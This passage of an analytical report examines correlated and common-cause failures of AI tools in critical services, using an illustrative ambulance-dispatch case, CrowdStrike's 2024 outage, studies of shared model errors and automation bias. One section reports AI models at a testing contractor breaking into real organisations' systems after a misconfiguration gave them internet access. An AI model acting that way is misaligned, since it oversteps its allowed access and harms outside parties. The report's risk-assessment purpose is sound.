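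Pooling limits the harm, but the update still reaches all nine services long before anyone detects it. Installing the update in one service first would limit the harm more. If that service switched to hand ranking after three messages in total since the update, it would take nearly seven hours to stop, but only three or four patients would have been under-ranked. The drawback is false alarms, because each service already misses about one emergency a day, so even a good update would trigger the rule on about one day in twelve.

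Buffers also need checking, because a buffer can depend on the system whose failure it guards against. In August 2026, a networking fault at AWS cut off part of the software company Vesta's service. Vesta had a working backup, but according to its *Production outage 8/18* (2026), the automatic switch to that backup relied on AWS's own health checks, which continued to pass. Staff had to switch by hand, 18 minutes after the failure began.

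In June 2026, a routine update at E2B, which provides isolated environments for running code, sent out an old database setting. E2B had several copies of its service running, but they all restarted at once and loaded the bad setting, so none was left to take over.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

A large common-cause failure at CrowdStrike shows the same race between spread and detection in ordinary software. The company's security program, Falcon, runs deep inside Windows and watches for signs of attack. CrowdStrike released new versions in stages, starting with its own staff, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But it also sent out small files describing new kinds of suspicious behaviour, and it did not release these in stages.

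CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how a bug went unnoticed for months. One type of file had 21 fields, but CrowdStrike's program supplied only 20 values to compare with them. The file type passed a stress test in March, and four early files worked, because the tests and those files all had a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard matches anything, so the program never needed the missing value. On 19 July 2024 a new file put a specific condition in that field. The program looked for a 21st value, read past the end of its list and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's checking software had approved the file because it was written to expect 21 values.

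CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). In those 78 minutes, the file reached enough machines to cause what was then widely called the worst IT failure in history. Microsoft put the number of machines at 8.5 million, less than one percent of all Windows machines (Doan and Day, 2024, *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft*). The crashes halted airline services and disrupted healthcare organisations and government agencies, and TechTarget found that the effects continued into the following week.

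Researchers later estimated the CrowdStrike outage's effect on American hospitals by checking at regular intervals whether their internet-facing systems responded. Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates* reports that at least 759 hospitals had some interruption, and that more than a fifth of the outages involved services that patients use directly. This method can detect whether a system stopped responding, but not whether a patient was harmed.

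Recovery took much longer than withdrawing the file, because the withdrawal protected machines that had not yet connected but did not repair those that had already crashed. By 29 July, ten days after the release, the number of Windows machines online and running Falcon was about 99 percent of what it had been before the update. That number normally varies by about one percent from week to week, so this was close to a full recovery.

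Customers who had stayed on an older version of Falcon still received the faulty file if their version dated from February 2024 or later. The file came through a separate update channel, which holding back the version did not affect. An inventory entry that reads "security software, version held back" would not have shown this, so the inventory should list every route by which a supplier can change a product. The ambulance services should ask whether their vendor can change the ranking rules without issuing a new version.

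The case also shows that the number of machines affected is a poor measure of a failure's impact. The share was below one percent, but those machines ran check-in desks and hospital systems. CrowdStrike has since begun releasing these files in stages, pausing to check for problems before each wider group receives them, and has given customers more control over when and where they install them. A deployer can ask suppliers for both in a contract.

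### A test contractor shared by four AI developers

Some shared suppliers leave no component in the finished product. One is Irregular, a startup that tests AI models for several developers before release, including their ability to carry out cyberattacks. It had roughly 45 employees, according to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*. In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into the systems of real organisations during Irregular's tests.

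OpenAI says its models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in the test environment gave them access. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* adds that its engineers had invented a company name for one exercise without realising it matched a real website. In a handful of runs, models attacked that site.

The evidence for a common source is fairly good. Semafor reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all pointed to a misconfiguration involving Irregular, and Irregular wrote in August that the public disclosures all concerned the same underlying issue. Google's case became public in September, and Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular confirmed this case was part of the same issue.

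The extent of the problem is less clear. In early August, Irregular declined to say whether other clients were affected, according to Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* notes that the company's later account did not give a total number of incidents either. Irregular has an interest in describing the cases as a single mistake that it has since fixed.

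Constantin argues that because the four announcements stem from one badly configured test environment, they show a problem with managing a supplier rather than what the models can do. An analyst should indeed not count them as four independent failures of containment, but the contractor's mistake explains only how the models got online. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said the models then made things worse by acting in powerful and unexpected ways. His company also maintains that the real site was so poorly secured that most leading models could have broken in, so the incident reveals little about any particular one.

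Detection was slow. Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems in May, and Irregular says it told the developers in late July. It says the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and that the logs were full of simulated attacks that looked equally suspicious. OpenAI describes a separate case at the UK's AI Security Institute, where staff contained the activity quickly, within about an hour of detecting unusual data transfers, though that hour doesn't include the time before detection.

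The four companies made separate announcements over seven weeks, so the public learned only gradually that the cases were connected. The twelve ambulance services have a similar weakness because one firm tested all three products. If that firm's recorded calls include hardly any from a heatwave, all three products could pass its tests with the same undetected flaw. The services can require the firm by contract to tell every customer immediately when it finds a fault in its own tests.

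### How much evidence there is that AI failures spread

These cases show that shared suppliers can cause simultaneous failures, but they provide much less evidence on whether an AI system's mistake will spread from one kind of infrastructure to another. Thapa and colleagues looked for evidence on this as one of five "dimensions" of security risk in critical infrastructure, which they illustrate with an AI assistant giving bad advice to a power-grid operator. They screened 250 sources, kept 226 and recorded which dimensions each one addressed.

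| Dimension | What it covers | Sources |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability emergence | New abilities that AI gives attackers and defenders | 157 |
| Infiltration pathways | Ways for a compromise to enter through data, models or suppliers | 65 |
| Cross-system propagation | How a failure moves between connected systems | 23 |
| Control authority | Whether staff, the AI or an attacker determines what happens | 40 |
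| Response capacity | Whether the organisation can detect, contain and recover from a failure | 35 |

The numbers add up to more than 226 because one source can address several dimensions. Only about one source in ten dealt with spread between systems, while seven in ten dealt with new capabilities.

The shortage of evidence does not mean that such spread is rare. Thapa and colleagues say that their counts reflect the amount of published evidence, not how often incidents happen, and that cascades between sectors are hard to observe. Their search may also have contributed to the shortage. It covered work on large general-purpose models and on security, so it would have missed much of what engineers know about accidental faults in narrow tools. It also ended in January 2026, before the cases at Irregular became public.

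The same shortage rules out confident claims in the other direction. Thapa and colleagues write that AI "plausibly introduces new coupling pathways", and the evidence supports little more than that. Nobody has a record of past cascades from which to calculate how often one will start with an AI tool and end in another sector, so any yearly probability for such a chain is a guess, even if an assessment presents it as a measurement.

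An assessor can still make claims about individual links. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), which considers much larger disasters, argues that evidence for one step in a pathway does not by itself support the rest. In the ambulance example, the regulator can state as fact that a cloud outage would stop all twelve tools, because the inventory shows it. It can estimate from records of past busy nights how soon calls would overflow into neighbouring regions. If it has no data on how hospitals cope when ambulances everywhere run late, it should describe that link as a possibility and ask the hospitals for their admission records.

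## Estimating how often many users will make the same error

The regulator's inventory shows that nine ambulance services share a vendor and eleven share a model, but not how often those services will go wrong together. Most organisations already have an average failure rate, but that doesn't show how often failures will coincide.

Suppose each of the twelve tools fails on 2% of days, meaning that it under-ranks so many emergencies that the service needs its neighbours' help. (Like every figure for these services, this one is illustrative.) An average of 12 × 0.02 = 0.24 tools then fail per day, whether the failures are unrelated or all come from one shared cause.

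| | Unrelated failures | One shared cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average number of services failing per day | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Days on which at least one fails | 79 a year | 7 a year |
| Days on which three or more fail | About one in two years | 7 a year |
| Days on which all twelve fail | Practically never (0.02¹²) | 7 a year |

The right-hand column has fewer bad days, but a service that fails there has no working neighbours, whereas a failing service in the left-hand column nearly always has ten or eleven. Real host systems fall somewhere between the two, and a few formulas help to estimate where.

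### Formulas for joint failure

Engineers who assess nuclear plants face the same problem with backup pumps and generators, and one of their simplest tools is the beta-factor model. It splits each component's failure probability, Q, into two parts. A fraction β comes from causes that strike every component at once, and the rest comes from causes peculiar to one component. The probability that all n components fail together is then roughly

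βQ + ((1 − β)Q)ⁿ

Suppose an emergency call stays at the bottom of the list only if the tool, a second automatic ranking and a call-handler all get it wrong. Each is wrong 2% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, all three fail on 0.02³ of calls, or 8 in a million. If all three share 10% of their errors and the rest are unrelated, they all fail on 0.002 + 0.018³ of calls, or about 2 in 1,000, which is 250 times as often.

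Nearly all of that comes from the first term, so a fourth check with the same weaknesses would barely change the result, whereas halving the shared fraction would halve it. After a near miss, a manager would therefore gain more by reducing that fraction than by adding another check of the same kind.

The model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause defeats every check. It also needs a value for β. Nuclear engineers can estimate one from long records of equipment failures, but nobody has such records for AI tools, so an assessor has to try several values and see whether the decision changes.

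A different formula applies when an organisation averages several opinions. If n opinions have errors of equal size and every pair of errors has correlation r, their average is only as reliable as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent opinions. The reason is that the variance of the average is (σ²/n)(1 + (n − 1)r), where σ² is the variance of one opinion, while m independent opinions would give σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the formula. With r = 0.5, twelve opinions are worth 1.8, and no number of them can ever be worth more than 1/r, or two. The formula suits numerical estimates, and is only a rough guide for yes-or-no votes.

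Where the same cases have gone through several systems, an assessor can measure joint failure by dividing the rate at which all the systems fail together by the product of their separate error rates. A ratio of 1 means that they fail together no more often than they would by chance. The ratio isn't comparable between sectors, though, because its maximum depends on the error rates. The maximum is 2 for two tools that are each wrong half the time, and 50 for two that are each wrong 2% of the time. It also helps to report the percentage of the best system's failures in which every other system fails too.

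### How much separately built systems err together

Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, measured how often competing commercial systems fail on the same input. They used an audit from 2020 to 2022 of systems from companies including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM. Three systems were tested on each of eleven datasets, which covered facial emotions, spoken commands and the sentiment of written text. For each dataset, they compared how often all three systems failed together with how often this would happen if their errors were independent. The ratios and shares below are calculated from the published error rates.

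| Dataset | Separate error rates | All three wrong, if independent | All three wrong, observed | Ratio | Share of the best system's errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spoken commands (DIGIT) | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% | 4.9 | 59% |
| Spoken commands (FLUENT) | 1.9%, 2.5%, 8.1% | 0.004% | 1.0% | About 260 | 53% |
| Text sentiment (WAIMAI) | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 0.3% | 6.5% | 22 | 59% |
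| Facial emotion (RAFDB) | 28.3%, 34.3%, 38.8% | 3.8% | 15.2% | 4.0 | 54% |

The ratios vary widely, mostly because the error rates do. The last column varies less, from 13% to 67% across all eleven datasets, and in most it is close to 50%. The 10% in the beta-factor example therefore looks optimistic. With β at 50%, three checks that are each wrong 2% of the time would all fail on about 1 case in 100, so the second and third checks together would only halve the error rate of the first.

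Some of this overlap exists because some cases are hard for everyone. Toups and colleagues tested that explanation on 656 photographs of skin lesions that two AI models and two dermatologists had judged, using biopsy results as the correct answers. The models failed together about as often as chance predicts on images that both dermatologists got right, but their results coincided more often than chance predicts on images that both dermatologists got wrong. In the commercial data, difficulty alone could explain the pattern only if about a quarter of all cases were some 3.5 times harder than average, which Toups and colleagues consider extreme. They expected shared training data and components to explain part of the rest, but couldn't check because the companies disclose too little.

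The remedy depends on why the tools make the same error. If three tools miss a call because the caller can barely speak, a fourth will probably miss it too, so the service needs to get more information, for instance by ringing back. If they miss it because all three vendors trained on the same archive, a tool with different training might catch it.

Improving one system did little to reduce the number of cases that every system got wrong. Those cases made up 27% of the errors that an improving system could have fixed, but only about 10% of the errors it did fix. In one year, Amazon's system corrected 78 such cases in the WAIMAI data and created 78 new ones. An ambulance service could therefore buy a more accurate tool without helping the callers whom every tool misses.

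Until someone measures the overlap in errors for dispatch tools or grid software, the overlap of about half found in these systems is a more defensible starting assumption than independence. It is only a starting assumption because these systems did short recognition tasks and are now at least four years old.

### Language models and the same wrong answers

Many newer products run on general-purpose language models, as eleven of the twelve ambulance tools do, so it matters how much those models differ. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 of them. It used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, the answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions on another, and 20 models' ratings of how well the résumé matched the job description in each of 1,800 pairs.

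On the first leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so random choice would have produced 33%. On the second leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more. More accurate models also agreed more, even across companies and designs. A Google model and a Writer model with no publicly stated connection gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

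The 60% figure measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both err, not how often both err. The measure is useless for tools that only decide whether a call belongs in the top band, because two such tools that both miss an emergency have necessarily made the same mistake. It is informative when wrong answers differ in their consequences. For example, two diagnostic tools may both miss a heart attack, but only one of them may call it indigestion. Kim and colleagues also point out that some wrong options are closer to the truth than others, so competent models might choose the same ones without sharing any flaw.

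Accuracy creates a further complication, since two highly accurate systems agree on most cases simply because both are right. An established measure called error consistency corrects for this. If the two accuracies are a₁ and a₂, independent systems would be right together or wrong together on a fraction

c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

of cases. With c_obs as the fraction actually observed, the measure is

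k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

which is 0 for independent systems and 1 for systems that always succeed and fail on the same cases. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, extended it so that two different wrong answers count as disagreement and so that a confident answer counts for more than a hesitant one. With this measure they too found that models' mistakes grow more similar as the models become more capable.

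The models in both studies are now well behind the best available, but a newer test, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), supports the same conclusion. When models answered a legal question wrongly, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though for 98.4% of the questions at least one model had the right answer. Correlated errors may not explain the whole shortfall, because a simple vote also lets weak models outvote the best one.

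Forecasting offers a test of the formula for effective opinions. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to give probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions whose answers were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and removing questions whose answers they had probably seen in training made almost no difference. Spiro estimates that the three models together are equivalent to about 1.3 independent forecasters. The formula above gives 1.2 for three models, and its result approaches 1.3 as more models with the same correlation are added.

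The 0.77 probably overstates how similar the models' reasoning is. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three. Two forecasters who ignored the questions and always answered close to 50% would both be about 0.5 too low for every event that happened and 0.5 too high for every event that didn't. Their errors would correlate almost perfectly, even though neither had learned anything from the other. Questions about public events also differ from emergency calls, where each tool receives unpublished details.

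Running one model several times adds little information. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents using the same model contributed about as much as 1.4 independent forecasters. The group was right 67.6% of the time and a single agent 70.2%, but the group's result has a margin of error of about five points, so the difference doesn't show that grouping the agents made them less accurate.

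### The same people rejected everywhere

Algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers use the same or closely similar algorithms, can also harm individuals when the same algorithm evaluates them everywhere they apply. In the largest study of this, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained records of nearly 3.4 million applicants and 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used the vendor pymetrics, which has applicants play online games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks. An algorithm trained for each position then recommends the applicant or doesn't, and employers are unlikely to consider anyone it doesn't recommend.

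To measure how often the same people were rejected across positions, the group compared one applicant's results at several positions with the results of different, randomly chosen applicants, one at each position. At every number of applications, rejection from all positions was more common for a single applicant than in this random baseline. Among people who applied to four positions, the algorithms rejected 10% from all four. Independent decisions at the average rejection rate of 41.8% would have rejected about 3% from all four. Among people who applied to ten, the algorithms rejected 4% from all ten, compared with about 1 in 6,000 by the same rough calculation.

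The group ran 939 applicants through 495 of the vendor's algorithms, which were not identical, and no applicant failed all of them. But the games were largely the same for all positions, and pymetrics reused each person's results for up to 330 days. Shared data can therefore link decisions even when each employer has its own model. In the ambulance example, the address database that all three products use could link their decisions in the same way. In a simulation of people applying more widely, the share rejected everywhere fell below 0.1% after 25 applications, compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

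By contrast, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies with no common screening system. The share of applicants rejected everywhere matched what would be expected if the companies had decided independently. The contrast is weaker than it looks, because the experimenters deliberately made the résumés about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so even unconnected recruiters would tend to reject some of the same people. The group had no independent measure of ability, so they can't say how many of those rejected everywhere would have done the job well.

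The study also covers only one vendor, which uses an unusual method, so it gives no rate for résumé screening, let alone for lending or medicine. It does show that the concentration index in an inventory can't replace measuring errors, because models may reject quite different people even if they come from one company, or the same people even if they come from rivals. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), an earlier paper on hiring, noted that people can get the same outcome everywhere even without a shared algorithm.

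### Whether a shared algorithm makes decisions worse

Measuring how correlated users' errors are doesn't settle whether the correlation is bad. In a model by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan (2021), a shared algorithm makes decisions worse overall even though it is more accurate than the alternatives. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, which Raghavan wrote with Hedden in 2026, summarises that model and then defends shared algorithms against several objections.

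In the model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each can use its own ranking of the candidates or a more accurate public one. Whatever the other firm does, each gains by using the public ranking, because it is less likely to pick badly. But if both use it, the second firm hires the next person on the same list, and there is no second ranking to correct the list if it overrates that person. Two separate rankings, each somewhat less accurate, contain more information together than the public one. For some levels of accuracy, the firms would therefore hire better people on average if both used their own rankings, even though each gains by switching to the public one.

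In a second model, by Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg, many firms use algorithms that are equally accurate and err independently. As the number of firms grows, the chance that only the best candidates get jobs approaches certainty, provided that very large errors are rare enough. Otherwise, hiring becomes almost random.

Hedden and Raghavan reply that both models compare a shared algorithm with decision-makers who err independently, and such people are hard to find. Human recruiters, for example, tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents. The skin-lesion study supports them, because its two dermatologists were right or wrong on the same cases even more often than the study's two models were. A service that replaces twelve copies of a tool with twelve dispatchers from the same training course may gain less independence than it expects.

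Hedden and Raghavan also argue that a shared algorithm can combine the information in separate ones. In their simulations, with 1,000 candidates, a single algorithm that averaged every firm's estimate beat separate algorithms, which beat an ordinary shared one. But the simulated estimates had independent errors, and the Colombian law benchmark shows how much less pooling may achieve when errors are correlated. Hedden and Raghavan themselves doubt whether anyone could build such a combined system at reasonable cost.

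Their other reason for optimism is market pressure. A firm that finds good candidates whom everyone else overlooks has a reason to keep its own method. According to later theoretical work that they cite, firms free to choose will lose at most half the total value that the best arrangement would give, and usually much less. This offers little reassurance about the ambulance services, which don't compete for callers and gain nothing from spotting what a neighbour missed.

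Hedden and Raghavan observe that the number of jobs doesn't depend on the algorithm, so a shared algorithm changes who goes without work but not how many people do. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which real language models rated real résumés. When every firm used the same model, the best candidates were less likely to find work than when firms used different ones, but those who did find work got employers they liked better. Firms did best when each used a recent model from a different company, although those models' errors were more correlated than those of a random mixture. For firms, accuracy can therefore matter more than diversity, at least in a simulation with a few dozen applicants.

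The fixed number of jobs is what makes the reply work, and many host systems have nothing like it. If every hospital's software misses the same tumour, no other patient gains a diagnosis. If every service's tool misses the same kind of heart attack, another caller may get an ambulance a little sooner, but that hardly makes up for a death. (Trading is different again, because one trader's error changes the prices that others react to.)

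One practical advantage of a shared tool is that a single correction fixes it for everyone. Twelve vendors would each have to find and fix the chest-pain fault, and some might never do so. Hedden and Raghavan add that bias is easier to trace when outcomes depend on a single ranking. That holds once somebody is looking for a fault. But when different tools disagree, dispatchers know which calls to check, and identical tools can never give them that signal.

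Perhaps the most compelling objection, according to Hedden and Raghavan, also concerns learning. When everyone acts on the same information, an option that did badly at first through bad luck may never be tried again. In their simulations of repeated choice between two options, groups that learned separately more often gathered enough evidence to identify the better one.

A risk manager's decision depends mainly on how harm grows with the number of failures. If twelve failures on one day do twelve times the harm of one, a shared tool is better if it fails less often than the separate ones. But harm may grow with the square of the number of failures, because neighbours that are also failing can't help. In that case, twelve separate tools that each fail independently on 2% of days would cause an average of 0.29 units of harm a day, and one shared tool with the same failure rate would cause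 2.88. The shared tool would have to fail on only 0.2% of days to break even. Ambulance services look more like this second case, so halving the error rate would not be enough to make a shared tool the better choice.

### Measuring correlation with a common set of test cases

The regulator can measure how often the three ambulance products err on the same calls by testing them all on one set of recorded calls. Separate acceptance tests aren't enough, even if every vendor reports 98% accuracy, because nobody can tell from three averages whether the errors fell on the same callers. Vendors should have to report the result for each call, and they shouldn't see the calls in advance, or they may tune their products to the test.

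The correct answers should come from hospital diagnoses. Having a language model mark the results would cost less, but the model would count any errors it shares with the tools as correct. Goel and colleagues found that nine language models used as judges all gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. One judge rated a smaller model from its own family 71% correct and a rival 67%, although on the multiple-choice version of the questions the smaller model had scored 41% and the rival 51%.

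The results go into what Toups and colleagues call a failure matrix, a table with a row for each call, a column for each tool and a 1 wherever the tool was wrong. Suppose two tools each miss 20 out of 1,000 life-threatening calls, including 8 that both miss.

| Measure | Calculation | Result | If errors were unrelated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calls on which both are right or both wrong | (968 + 8) / 1,000 | 97.6% | 96.1% |
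| Joint failure ratio | 0.008 / (0.02 × 0.02) | 20 | 1 |
| Share of one tool's misses that the other shares | 8 / 20 | 40% | 2% |
| Error consistency, k | (0.976 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608) | 0.39 | 0 |
| Effective number of tools | 2 / (1 + 0.39) | 1.4 | 2 |

The first row looks reassuringly close to chance, which is why raw agreement is a poor measure for accurate tools. The third is probably the easiest to explain to a board: if one tool misses an emergency, the other will miss it too four times in ten. (The last row can use k as the correlation because the two tools have equal error rates.)

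A thousand calls is about the smallest useful sample. If the errors were unrelated, the expected number of joint misses would be 0.4, so the 8 observed are clear evidence of a link, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 16 per thousand. The twelve services take 600 life-threatening calls a day, so getting a larger sample mostly requires matching call records to hospital records. The regulator should add extra calls from unusual conditions, such as heatwaves, and report them separately so that they don't distort the ordinary error rates.

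The matrix should also be broken down by type of caller, because an average can hide differences between groups in correlation as well as in error rate. In the skin-lesion data, the models failed together 8.2% more often than the baseline on the darkest skin and 1.5% less often on the lightest. The dermatologists showed no such difference.

Somebody should then read every call that all the tools missed. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 language models got wrong. On seven of those, at least 36 models chose the same wrong answer. Such strong agreement may reveal a shared misconception, but the answer key should also be checked for errors. Whoever reads the ambulance calls might find a mistaken hospital record, a caller nobody could have understood, or a recognisable kind of patient whom every vendor's training data left out.

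A column for experienced dispatchers who rank the same calls by hand would also be useful. If they miss the same calls as the tools, switching to hand ranking will help during an outage but won't catch those calls. Spiro's results give some reason to expect overlap. Before ChatGPT existed, human forecasters' biases already varied by subject much as the models' later did, although that comparison covered only five subjects.

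A shared blind spot becomes a common-cause failure when many of the cases it affects occur at once. Suppose every tool misses half of all heatstroke calls. On a normal day, when 6 of the 600 life-threatening calls are for heatstroke, the tools miss 3 of those and about 9 of the others. In a heatwave with 120 heatstroke calls among the 600, they would miss about 67 emergencies instead of 12, in every region on the same afternoon. The regulator can get the miss rate from the failure matrix and the number of heatstroke calls to expect from weather and hospital records.

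The regulator can't use recorded calls to estimate how often a cloud provider will go down or a vendor will send out a faulty update. It should estimate those joint failures separately, from the inventory and the suppliers' incident records. The test results also apply only to the versions tested, so the regulator should repeat the test after each major update and compare the joint misses as well as the averages.

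## Checking whether people and fallbacks can absorb a failure

Each control room has safeguards that could prevent harm when the AI fails, so counting the emergencies that every tool would miss in a heatwave does not show how many people would be harmed. The northern region has a call-handler who rereads low-ranked calls, and all twelve services have a written procedure for ranking by hand. An assessor will learn little by merely confirming that these safeguards exist. It is better to ask of each one whether someone will notice the error, whether that person can act before it does harm, and whether the service can keep working without the AI.

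A safeguard may work against one kind of failure but not another. Rereading catches wrong rankings but is useless in an outage, when there are no rankings to reread. Ranking by hand helps in an outage, but if the tool keeps running with a fault, nobody will start ranking by hand until someone notices the fault.

### Will someone notice the error?

The main reason to doubt a human check is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Much of the recent evidence comes from medicine, where experimenters can give doctors wrong advice on cases with known answers.

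In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each image came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was the output of a new AI product. In fact the experimenters had chosen it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, reports these results:

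| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The experiment shows that wrong suggestions can mislead experts, but not how often a real product would do so. The suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and no patient's treatment depended on the readings. Correct suggestions may also have helped the experts, so wrong ones may not account for the whole gap between the columns.

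An under-ranked emergency is a slightly different error, because the tool has failed to flag something. Sánchez describes a small eye-tracking study of such failures, in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI missed, the readers detected a median of 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they worked with the AI. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so this too is a sign that readers are susceptible to them, not an estimate of detection rates in ordinary screening.

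Experience seems to help people resist an AI's mistakes, though not reliably. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers chose "unremarkable" in 63% of readings when working alone, but in only 23% with the AI. Very experienced readers chose it in 63% of readings both times. Each figure comes from only 30 readings. Still, an ambulance service should worry most about shifts that rely on inexperienced staff, such as a night shift covered by agency workers new to the job.

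Wrong advice from a language model can mislead doctors even when they have been trained to evaluate it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the experimenters had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was probably larger. Because every doctor had taken the course, the trial can't show whether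 the course helped.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a remedy in a larger trial. 72 trained doctors worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in the advice for three. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, a traffic light showing how three other language models rated the advice. They scored 7.6 points higher than the doctors without these cues, although the plausible range is 1.4 to 13.9.

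The traffic light may work less well outside the trial. The experimenters invented the errors, so the three other models were not especially likely to make the same ones. Models often make the same real errors, and an error that all of them make could get a green light.

Explanations and sources are another common remedy, but they can backfire. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the effect. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 doctors an assistant that answered questions about skin disease and cited medical sources. The doctors first answered alone, then saw the assistant's answer and could change their own. Their average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

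The danger was that doctors who had been right would switch to the assistant's wrong answer. In these cases, doctors kept their own answer 92% of the time when they judged that none of the citations supported the wrong one, but only 35% of the time when they thought a citation did. These percentages come from only 48 decisions, and the doctors' own judgement of the citations determined the grouping, so something else about the persuasive cases may have contributed.

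*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* gives some evidence against automation bias, from a randomised trial with real patients. An algorithm did barely better than chance at distinguishing the notes of doctors who had received the chatbot's report from the notes of those who hadn't. This suggests that the doctors weren't copying the chatbot wholesale, but such a comparison could easily miss a few wrong diagnoses. The problem also isn't unique to machines. Sánchez cites an experiment in which wrong advice harmed doctors' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert.

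These studies cast doubt on the northern region's assumption that its ambulance call-handler catches nine in ten under-ranked emergencies. If she caught only 45%, about the rate at which the most experienced radiologists resisted a wrong suggestion, some 200 a year would get past her instead of 37. Because the 45% comes from reading mammograms, it can't predict her catch rate, but it is a reason to measure it. To do that, the service could have her rate a random sample of calls before she sees the tool's ranking. When her rating and the tool's differ, the more urgent one should stand until somebody has spoken to the caller again, because Chanda's doctors gave up correct answers even after committing to them first.

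The measurement should include busy hours. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that people are especially likely to skip their own checks under heavy mental load. So a heatwave would increase the tools' shared errors and weaken the human check at the same time.

### Can they act in time?

Noticing an error helps only if enough time remains to correct it. The ambulance services allow eight minutes for a life-threatening call. Suppose the northern call-handler rereads a call two minutes after it arrives, takes a minute to ring back and another to get the dispatcher to send a crew. That leaves four minutes for the drive. If the reread slips to five minutes, one minute is left, and the check will miss the limit almost every time even if she spots every error. (The margins differ widely between sectors: an air-defence operator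 under fire may have only seconds.)

Whether she keeps rereading the calls properly depends on her workload. Suppose nine in ten calls get a low ranking and each takes a minute to reread. The service averages about 42 calls an hour, which gives her about 38 minutes of rereading, so an assessor who visited on an ordinary day would see the check working perfectly. On a busy evening with 100 calls an hour, she would have 90 minutes of rereading to do every hour. Above about 67 calls an hour, she must fall behind or skim.

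A dispatcher also needs permission to disagree with the AI. Sánchez notes that a doctor who follows a wrong recommendation may be liable for the misdiagnosis, while one who rejects a correct recommendation may be liable for ignoring available information. A dispatcher whose manager questions every override will soon stop overriding. Sánchez suggests tracking how often staff override the AI as a possible safety indicator, but says the indicator needs testing first. A falling override rate is hard to interpret on its own, since it could mean the tool has improved or staff have stopped checking it.

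### Can the service continue without the AI?

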